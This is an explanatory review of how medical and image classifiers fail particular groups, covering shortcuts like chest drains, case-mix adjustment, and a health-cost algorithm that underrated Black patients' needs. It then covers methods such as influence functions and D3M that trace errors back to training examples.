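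The researchers sorted test images into clusters that the classifier represented similarly, then looked for features that distinguished the clusters with the most and least accurate predictions. Drains stood out among these features, and the classifier was more confident that a patient had pneumothorax when a drain was visible, in both collections, for both sexes, and whether or not the patient had the disease. The table gives the share of patients with a drain.

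| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures could explain why the gap reversed between the collections. In the NIH collection, men with pneumothorax have a drain more often than women with the disease, so a classifier that relies on drains finds it more easily in men. In CheXpert, men without pneumothorax have a drain more often than women without it, so the same classifier raises more false alarms for men.

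To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common among men and women in a CheXpert test set. The gap was significant before this change (p < 0.001) but not after it (p > 0.1). A smaller gap may remain, since only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels. The NIH images without pneumothorax had no drain labels, so the researchers could not run the full test on the NIH data.

They found a similar pattern for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the classifier seemed to rely on heart monitor cables. Among atelectasis cases, 99% of the images they checked in the best cluster showed cables, compared with 50% in the worst. They did not test whether equalising the cables would close the gap between the sexes.

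Adding women to the training data would not by itself stop a classifier from relying on drains. A more direct fix would be to add pneumothorax patients without drains and people with drains but no pneumothorax. Olesen and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on such data.

### How much the share of women matters in newer models

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, measured the size of the effect on a third public collection, MIMIC-CXR, where the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They took a network already trained on a random sample of the collection and trained it further on sets ranging from 0% to 100% women in steps of 10%. They did the same for other attributes. The table gives the estimated improvement on a group when its share rises from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups.

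| Attribute | Gain in AUC | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Age (under or over 60) | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Frontal or side view | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Portable or fixed scanner | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Random halves | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The share of women had little effect here, several times less than the type of image. This result does not refute Larrazabal and colleagues, because it concerns one disease and the starting network had already trained on images of both sexes. It also does not extend to other kinds of image, since the gain in AUC for sex in the same study was 0.032 on the HAM10000 skin lesion pictures.

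Alloula and colleagues think that the difference depends on how far apart a network places two groups in its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image. If sick women and sick men get similar numbers, and healthy women and healthy men do too, the network can apply what it learns from one sex to the other. The researchers measured the separation by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups fall in the same region. They proved that if this distance is at most ε for images with the same label, and two versions of a model differ only in how researchers trained the last layer, then

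|change in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

When ε is small, the mix of groups can therefore have little effect on a group beyond its effect on overall accuracy. A large ε removes this guarantee but does not imply that the mix matters. In experiments, however, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to the mix. With two larger chest X-ray models, balancing by sex or race made little difference, but balancing by view or scanner raised average accuracy by two to three percentage points. A developer could measure the separation first and spend money on balancing only the attributes that seem to matter.

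The theorem implies little about some newer models, because their representations separate the sexes almost perfectly. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) predicted sex from the representation of one such model, Rad-DINO, with an AUC of 0.997. The layers from which race was hardest to predict produced the largest gaps in performance, so the ease of predicting a group did not indicate how poorly the model performed on it.

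Several other tests also found small gaps between the sexes:

- *CLARiTy* (2025) reports a gap of 0.001 to 0.003 in AUC on the official NIH test set, averaged over diseases, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 between age bands. An average can hide gaps that favour men for one disease and women for another.
- *From Detection to Mitigation* reports gaps of 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race, using a measure based on precision.
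- *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports higher performance on men in three collections, most clearly in CheXpert.

*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) compared models trained on men, on women and on both. Training on both usually gave the best results, but the combined set was also larger, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more data.

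Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) also tested general-purpose models in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of 1,500 CheXpert images for each of three conditions. Each set had equal numbers of men and women with and without the condition, similar ages for both sexes and one study per patient. All three models had a slightly higher AUC on men for cardiomegaly (by 0.013 to 0.030) and for fluid in the lungs (by 0.007 to 0.045). The difference was not consistent for pleural effusion.

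The clearest gap between the sexes was in false alarms. Among patients without cardiomegaly, Gemini correctly cleared 49.3% of men and 40.5% of women, a difference of 8.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 16.2). But the study made 27 comparisons between the sexes, and chance alone would make one or two look significant.

### When a gap comes from the mix of cases

Matching patients by age, as Haupt and colleagues did, removes one difference between the groups, but others may remain. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness even when the test data represent the population well. The best possible model can still have different error rates for two groups if one has more cases that are hard to judge. Medical researchers call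 the mix of easy and hard cases the case mix.

Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild cases of a disease, regardless of the patient's group. In group A, 80% of cases are severe, and in group B, 40% are. The table shows the results for 1,000 sick people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases detected | 760 of 800 | 380 of 400 |
| Mild cases detected | 120 of 200 | 360 of 600 |
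| All cases detected | 88% | 74% |
| Detection rate if 60% of cases were severe | 81% | 81% |

The gap of 14 percentage points comes entirely from severity, which is a confounder because it differs between the groups and affects detection. The last row removes its influence with a weighted comparison. The evaluator picks a common mix, here 60% severe and 40% mild, and weights each group's results to match it:

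0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%

In a slightly different version, Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population's results to match one group's mix, then compare the weighted result with that group's actual result. For group B, the weighted detection rate is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, the same as its actual rate.

Weighting can also reveal a gap that doesn't show up in the overall rates. Suppose another model detects 80% of severe and 50% of mild cases in group A, and still detects 95% and 60% in group B. Its overall detection rate is 74% in both groups, even though it does worse on group A at both levels of severity.

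### Why the gap can still matter to patients

In the first example, the model misses 260 of the 1,000 sick people in group B and 120 in group A. The weighted comparison does not change those numbers. If early treatment works best, many of the patients whose mild disease was missed may be those doctors could have helped most. Raising detection of mild cases from 60% to 80% would find 120 more patients in group B and 40 more in group A. A developer who dismissed the gap as a difference in case mix might overlook the improvement that would help group B most.

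The case mix may itself result from unequal care. For example, group A may have more severe cases because its members wait longer to see a doctor. Late diagnosis would then partly explain the model's higher detection rate for group A.

The measure of severity can also be biased. If doctors tend to underrate illness in group B, some of its "mild" cases are really severe, so the model should detect more than 60% of that group's "mild" cases. Equal detection rates for "mild" cases would then hide the model's worse performance on group B.

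A gap that disappears after adjustment can still point to a fault. Making chest drains equally common removed most of the gap between men and women, much as equalising severity does in the example. But severe disease is easier to see, whereas a drain is a result of treatment, so the classifier still needed repair after the adjustment had located the cause of the gap.

### Choosing what to adjust for

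To decide which adjustment makes sense, Pfohl and colleagues draw causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Their graphs connect the model's input, the correct answer and the group. In an X-ray, the disease affects the image, so the arrow runs from the correct answer to the input. Groups can then differ in two basic ways:

- In a label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Comparing sick people with sick people and healthy with healthy removes the gap, provided the model does not use group membership.
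- In a presentation shift, the disease is equally common but looks different. That comparison does not generally remove the gap.

In the severity example, sick people in the two groups have images that look different, which is a presentation shift. Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of a label shift by giving every group in their test the same share of sick patients, but severity could still have differed between the groups.

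Some models predict an outcome from its causes, such as a future illness from risk factors. Groups may differ in their risk factors even though each factor carries the same risk in every group. In that case, adjusting for the risk factors removes the gap.

One limit of a weighted comparison is that it doesn't show whether accuracy is low because the cases are hard or because the model was badly trained. In the example, 60% might be the best that any model could achieve on mild cases, or it might be low because the training data contained few of them. The weighted results would be the same either way. Retraining with more mild cases could show which explanation is right.

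Second, the comparison needs similar cases in both groups. A model can tell the sexes apart almost perfectly from an X-ray, so few women's images have a close match among men's. Adjusting for the whole image would in effect compare women with women and find no gap, however badly the model performed. An evaluator has to adjust for something narrower, such as severity or the presence of a drain.

### Patients missing from the data

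Hospital collections contain only people who had an X-ray. If the chance of having one depends on both illness and group, the data have selection bias. A model can then look accurate for everyone in the data but be wrong about the wider population.

Pfohl and colleagues simulated such a case. Healthy people in both groups had an 80% chance of entering the data, but sick people had a 50% chance in the first group and 25% in the second. Among people in the data whose true risk of illness was 50%, the share who were sick was therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 38%, in the first group and 0.25/(0.25 + 0.8), or 24%, in the second. A model that fits these data perfectly for each group will underestimate the risk in both, and by more in the second.

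The predictions would look accurate in a test on the same data, because the same people are missing from the test. Reweighting cannot correct the error unless the evaluator knows how people were selected. Selection is less harmful if it depends only on information that the model uses. If doctors order X-rays purely by age and the model knows each patient's age, the best model for the selected patients is also right about the others. Otherwise, the evaluator needs outside evidence, such as a sample of people who had an X-ray whether or not a doctor would have ordered one.

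## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A medical model can also pass its tests because its labels measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its purpose was to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict each patient's cost. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. The evidence for this cause is unusually strong because the researchers could change the training label and keep everything else the same.

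### From risk score to extra care

Care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide who should get it. By industry estimates, such algorithms scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but the algorithm did not use race. At the hospital in the study, the score had these consequences:

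- Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme.
- For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.
- Patients below the 55th percentile got neither.

The hospital gave the researchers the scores, claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers also knew which quantity the algorithm predicted, whereas the auditors of commercial gender classifiers had known almost nothing about how the vendors trained those systems. The records covered the year each score was about, so the researchers could compare the predictions with patients' actual costs and health.

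### Sicker at the same score

The main test was for calibration. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here E is the average. The algorithm nearly passed this test when Y was cost but failed it when Y was illness.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
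| Cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At these scores, care for Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than care for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse laboratory results than white patients with the same score. The laboratory results showed more severe diabetes and anaemia, worse kidney function and higher cholesterol. Going by earlier research on diabetes, the difference in long-term blood sugar implies a 30% difference in death rates.

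The care programme could have distorted these comparisons by improving the health of the people it enrolled. The researchers ran several checks that ruled out a large effect.

### Less spending on the same illness

The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a score that accurately predicted cost would tend to understate how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients with an average of 4.8 conditions cost about as much as white patients with an average of 3.8, so spending per condition was roughly a fifth lower for Black patients.

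This would not have been visible from average costs alone. Black patients cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, because they were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2. They also had fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, work and childcare problems, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The study does not measure how much each reason contributed, but the label has the same fault whichever reason mattered most.

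### How many Black patients missed out

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a list of patients without the health gap. They compared white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. Among those who qualified automatically, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

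The 46.5% shows how large the gap was, but a real algorithm is unlikely to reach it. The swaps used illnesses from the year the score was supposed to predict, which an algorithm cannot know in advance. They also only replaced white patients with Black patients, although some white patients below the threshold may have been sicker than people above it.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the error, but there is no clear sign that they did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores, a difference well within chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

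### Changing only the label

The researchers then trained three models of their own on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their labels. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs and chronic conditions in the test data.

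| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Retraining the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The patients and inputs stayed the same, so the change of label must have caused the increase.

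The health label also had few drawbacks. The patients it selected accounted for a smaller share of total costs than those the total-cost label selected, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs, the costs a care programme can hope to reduce. Even a developer who cared only about saving money would have done better with the avoidable-cost label, which also selected more Black patients than the total-cost label did.

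The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients from across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. They kept the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

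That result comes from a trial version and a single measure of bias, which counted chronic conditions. Health was part of the new label, so an improvement on that measure is not surprising. Results for blood pressure or blood sugar would have been a more independent check.

The remaining 16% could come from the cost component of the new label. But even a perfect label might leave some gap, because Black patients were sicker on average. A model that isn't given patients' race will tend to underestimate need in the sicker group if its other inputs don't fully capture the difference in health. Case mix can produce a similar gap between groups in X-ray tests.

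### Why more data would not have fixed it

Adding Black patients to the training data would have left most of the error in place. The cost labels on their records would have been just as low, so the model would only have learned the spending gap more precisely. At most, the extra data could have corrected the score's 3% to 4% underestimate of Black patients' costs.

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health-care organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) distinguish this fault from a lack of diverse data. Their example of a data problem is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. It measures the right quantity but is less accurate for Black patients, probably because its developers relied mainly on data from white patients, so more varied data could help.

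In their work with dozens of organisations, the researchers found algorithms trained to predict the wrong thing far more often than algorithms trained on data that lacked diversity. One example is software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. A clinic may want to know who will choose not to come, but its records of missed appointments also include people who could not get there.

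A test that used cost as the expected answer would have missed the fault in the care algorithm, because the algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. The company said the research had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was true, but hospitals were using the score to decide who needed care.

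The *Playbook* therefore advises evaluators to write down what the algorithm ought to predict before looking at what it does predict, a step no automatic check can do for them. They can then plot the ideal quantity against the score, separately for each group.

### Medical records are distorted too

One objection to the study is that its measures of health also depend on access to care. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so people with poor access may have unrecorded illnesses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the problem with a model trained to predict whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a person with diabetes. The model underestimated the true risk of diabetes in every group, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

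The objection weakens the repair more than it weakens the finding. If Black patients have more unrecorded illnesses than white patients, the true health gap at a given score was larger than the study reported. But a model trained on recorded conditions will underestimate Black patients' needs, in much the same way that a skin classifier trained on dermatologists' votes could learn to miss cancers on dark skin.

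Laboratory results do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for people who had the test. If Black patients got tested only when they were very ill, their average results would exaggerate the gap. The *Playbook* accepts that all of its health measures have some bias, but it considers them far less biased than cost and recommends using as many as possible. Here, the diagnoses and the test results led to the same conclusion.

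Extra care may not help the sickest patients most. Health systems assume that it does, and Obermeyer and colleagues follow them in using need as the standard. To test this assumption, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally in a randomised trial.

### When there is no better label

The hospital already had health data that could replace the cost label, but other developers may have only the proxy. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalysed the synthetic records, modelled on the real ones, that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. It found that using fewer inputs could make a model trained on cost both more accurate about medical need and more equitable. This can happen when an input predicts the proxy better than the real target. Living near a hospital, for instance, might predict higher spending without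 predicting worse health.

Leaving out only the group label is often not enough, as the care algorithm showed. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much bias can get through. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then raised men's scores by an average of b points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained a model on the altered scores without telling it anyone's gender. To measure the bias, they compared the model's predictions for male and female versions of the same application. In theory, it should be

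bias = bias without the alteration + 2b × d

where d is how far the estimated probability that an applicant is male rises when the application changes from the female to the male version. In this data d was 0.91, so with b = 1, about 1.8 of the 2 points of added bias would reach the predictions. The text of the applications revealed gender almost perfectly even without an explicit label.

Isley and colleagues reduced the bias by having a language model score each application on hundreds of criteria chosen by experts, then using those scores as inputs to a new model. The new model narrowed the gap between men and women and selected better applicants, as judged by the original scores. However, the researchers had added the bias themselves, so they knew its form and had the correct answers to test against. In health care, criteria based on medical records could still miss illnesses that doctors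 never diagnosed.

### Products and rules since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out online. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The researchers hoped the manufacturer would include their improvements in a future version.

The industry seems to have made limited progress. Obermeyer (2024) said in written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms remained in use and that many developers still sold cost predictions as predictions of "health needs". The testimony did not name the products, so it does not show whether Impact Pro was one of them.

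Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what the algorithms predict, and that evaluators test those predictions for each protected group on independent data. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests for free. Senator Ron Wyden (2024) said the Optum tool had come into general use because "there was nobody watching".

Two federal rules reduced oversight in 2026. In July, the health department, HHS, ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI, a civil rights law that covers organisations receiving federal money (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the regulations had prohibited discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. The care algorithm did not use race, and the study describes its bias as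 inadvertent, so a complaint about a similar product would probably have to rest on its effects.

The second rule concerns the information that developers must provide. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified health-record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 kinds of information about the tool, including its intended use, training data and performance. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. A rule finalised on 26 October 2026 removes both requirements.

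ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says that it reduces the burden on developers and health-care providers. Most of the rule takes effect in late December, 60 days after publication, and some parts on 1 January 2027. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that it is expected to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. Hospitals can still ask a vendor what its score predicts and compare the scores with illness in their own records, but they may have to negotiate for information that the certification rules used to guarantee.

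## Finding the training examples behind a group's errors

Replacing each patient's label removed most of the care algorithm's bias. A spurious correlation is harder to repair because every label may be correct, and the problem is which features occur together in the data. Some methods score each training example by its effect on a group's errors. Removing the most harmful examples and retraining works well for small image classifiers, but the scores are less reliable for large language models and take much more compute to check.

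### Waterbirds and blond men

Most of this work uses two image tasks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so a model can do well using only the background (*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, 2025).

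The second task is to predict whether the person in a photograph from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has blond hair. Women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set, so a model can learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. The table shows how many training images each group has. The counts for the birds come from Kumar (2026), *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, and those for the faces come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*.

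| Waterbirds | Images | CelebA | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Women, not blond | 71,629 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Men, not blond | 66,874 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Women, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Men, blond | 1,387 |

With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. But worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. CelebA's worst group, blond men, makes up 0.9% of the training images, so in a test with the same mix, getting 59% of them wrong adds only half a percentage point to the overall error rate.

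Accuracy on the training images did not reveal the problem either, because the same models correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in their worst group. A large network can classify most images by their background and memorise the few exceptions, but memorising them does not help it classify new images of waterbirds on land.

### Finding a failing group that nobody has labelled

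Sagawa and colleagues could measure worst-group accuracy because they had chosen the backgrounds themselves. In most collections, nobody has recorded the feature that matters. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method that searches for failing groups in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, turns each test image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and so do phrases that describe them.
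2. **Slice.** A clustering program groups images that have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

In the second step, the probability that an image belongs to cluster j is proportional to

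P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

where z is the image's embedding, y its correct label and ŷ the model's prediction. A higher γ gives more weight to the kind of error and less to the content of the picture. On Waterbirds, a good result would be a cluster of waterbirds that the model had called landbirds, with a description like "forest".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with a known failing group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, the model did badly on the group because the group was rare, because of a spurious correlation, or because many of the group's labels were wrong. Domino found the group in 36% of the cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For ordinary photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of fault.

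For spurious correlations in photographs, however, the much simpler method of sorting test images by correct label and prediction did better. This makes sense for a task like Waterbirds, where most waterbirds that the model calls landbirds are probably from the failing group, waterbirds pictured on land. An evaluator who suspects a spurious correlation can therefore start by looking through the errors of each type.

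Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security, since a model may fail on groups that the tool misses. CLIP was trained on web data, so it may be worse at picking out groups that are rare on the web. As with any search through many subgroups, the evaluator needs to test a suspected group on new images.

### Influence functions

Once the evaluator knows which group fails, the next step is to find the training examples responsible. Data attribution estimates how each training example affects a model's output. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain and compare, but Waterbirds would need 4,795 retrainings, one for each image. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. If training example z were missing, the loss on a test example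 t would change by about

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The terms have these meanings:

- **L** is the loss, a number that is high when the model's output fits the correct answer badly, and n is the number of training examples.
- **∇L(z)** is the gradient. For each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, it gives the rate at which the loss on z changes as that parameter changes.
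- **H** is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move without z. They move further in directions that barely affect the loss on the other examples.
- **∇L(t)ᵀ** converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test example.

The result is positive if z is helpful, meaning that removing it would make the output worse, and negative if z is harmful. For a test picture of a waterbird on land, the harmful examples would probably include many landbirds on land, because they strengthen the link between land and the label "landbird".

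Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. But the formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) also points out that inverting the Hessian of a large model takes a lot of computation. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25.6 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 650 trillion entries. Practical methods therefore use approximations.

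### Datamodels

*Datamodels* (2022) takes a more experimental approach. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the training data and record each model's output on one test example. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the output from the list of training examples used:

predicted output = the sum of τᵢ over every training example i in the subset

The score τᵢ is the estimated contribution of example i. If models trained on a certain landbird photograph tend to be less confident about the test picture's correct label, the photograph gets a negative score.

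The formula assumes that contributions add up, which is not always true. If the training data contain two copies of a photograph, removing both may have a large effect even if removing either one alone has none.

Fitting a datamodel this way takes a very large number of training runs. A method called TRAK instead compresses each gradient to a shorter list of numbers, then estimates the scores from these with a formula similar to the influence function. It usually averages the results over 100 models, each trained on half the data. Training these models takes about as much compute as 50 full training runs, which is practical for Waterbirds but not for a large language model.

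### Removing the most harmful examples

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, used TRAK scores to repair classifiers. Their method, D3M, needs group labels only for a validation set, a small collection of images kept out of training. It works as follows:

1. Compute every training example's score for each validation image, then average the scores within each group. The average τ(g)ᵢ estimates how much example i helps the model on group g.
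2. Combine the averages into one score for each training example, giving more weight to the groups on which the model does worse.
3. Remove every example with a negative combined score and train a new model on the rest.

The combined score is

Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g)

where both sums run over the groups and ℓ_g is the original model's average loss on group g. Suppose there are two groups, with losses of 2.0 and 0.1. Their weights are then 87% and 13%. A training example that scores −0.3 for the first group and +0.4 for the second gets a combined score of about −0.21, so the method removes it even though it helps the second group more than it harms the first.

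Jain and colleagues compared D3M with two simpler ways to balance the groups. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws them so that each group appears equally often in training. Both need a group label for every training example.

The comparison included two tasks besides the bird and hair ones. In the first, the model judged whether a celebrity was young or old, after training on data in which most young people were women and most old people were men. In the second, MultiNLI, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in MultiNLI's contradictions, so a model can rely on them to predict a contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

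| | Birds | Hair | Age | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.9 | 45.9 | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| D3M | 87.2 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Subsampling | 85.5 | 88.3 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Reweighting | 81.2 | 88.4 | 75.6 | 68.4 |

D3M matched or beat both balancing methods on every task while using fewer group labels. Its advantage was largest on the sentence task, where balancing hardly helped.

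D3M also discarded less data than balancing the groups by subsampling. The age task had about 40,000 training images from the common groups and 10,000 from the rare ones, so balancing them meant removing 30,000. D3M got its result by removing about 10,000. (The paper also says that D3M removed 2.4 times fewer images than balancing, which would be 12,500.) Subsampling discards an even larger share of the images on the other image tasks. It keeps four times the number in the smallest group, which is 224 of the 4,795 bird images and 5,548 of the 162,770 face images.

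As a control, Jain and colleagues also removed images at random and retrained. D3M improved worst-group accuracy more than random removal did, so the improvement depended on which images were removed as well as how many.

On the age task, the most harmful categories included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with stubble or bushy eyebrows, and many of these images were mislabeled. Removing the five most harmful categories entirely raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Wrong labels therefore seem to account for some of the errors. If so, correcting them might work as well as removing the images, and it would keep the data.

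### Using the scores to find the groups

The scores can also reveal failing groups, which would replace Domino's separate search. Each validation image has a list of scores, one for every training example. An automatic version of D3M finds the direction in which these lists vary most and splits the images of each class along it. The two groups depend on different training examples. Without group labels, this version reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% on the birds, 83.8% on hair and 76.0% on age.

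Jain and colleagues also tried the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the strawberry class, it separated fruit on a plate from fruit elsewhere. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, another version of the paper, reports that worst-group accuracy for strawberries rose from 35.6% to 50.5%, while accuracy over all of ImageNet fell by 0.2 percentage points. The strawberry figures are imprecise because each class has only 50 test images. A person still has to look at the images to work out what distinguishes the two groups.

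### Simple balancing and careful tuning

D3M's gains look smaller beside the work of Idrissi and colleagues, who got much better results from ordinary training. The table gives their worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| | Birds | Hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 |

Ordinary training on the birds did 28 percentage points better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiment than in Jain and colleagues', which left little room for balancing to improve the result. Idrissi and colleagues used a larger network, tried 50 combinations of training settings, and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets.

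A small validation set with group labels can therefore prevent many of the errors before anyone changes the training data. D3M's 29-point improvement on the birds also depends partly on a weak starting point. Applying D3M to a model as well tuned as Idrissi and colleagues' would better show how much the removal itself contributes.

Subsampling does as well as reweighting, even though it discards 95% of the pictures and reweighting discards none. One reason is that a network trained with reweighting can memorise the waterbirds on land. It sees each of them about 62 times as often as each landbird on land, but there are still only 56 pictures of them. Subsampling leaves so few landbirds on land that the background no longer predicts the label. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because it is faster and its results remain stable during long training.

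Sagawa and colleagues had encountered the same problem with a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. On the hair task, the method did not help when the network could memorise every training image. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%.

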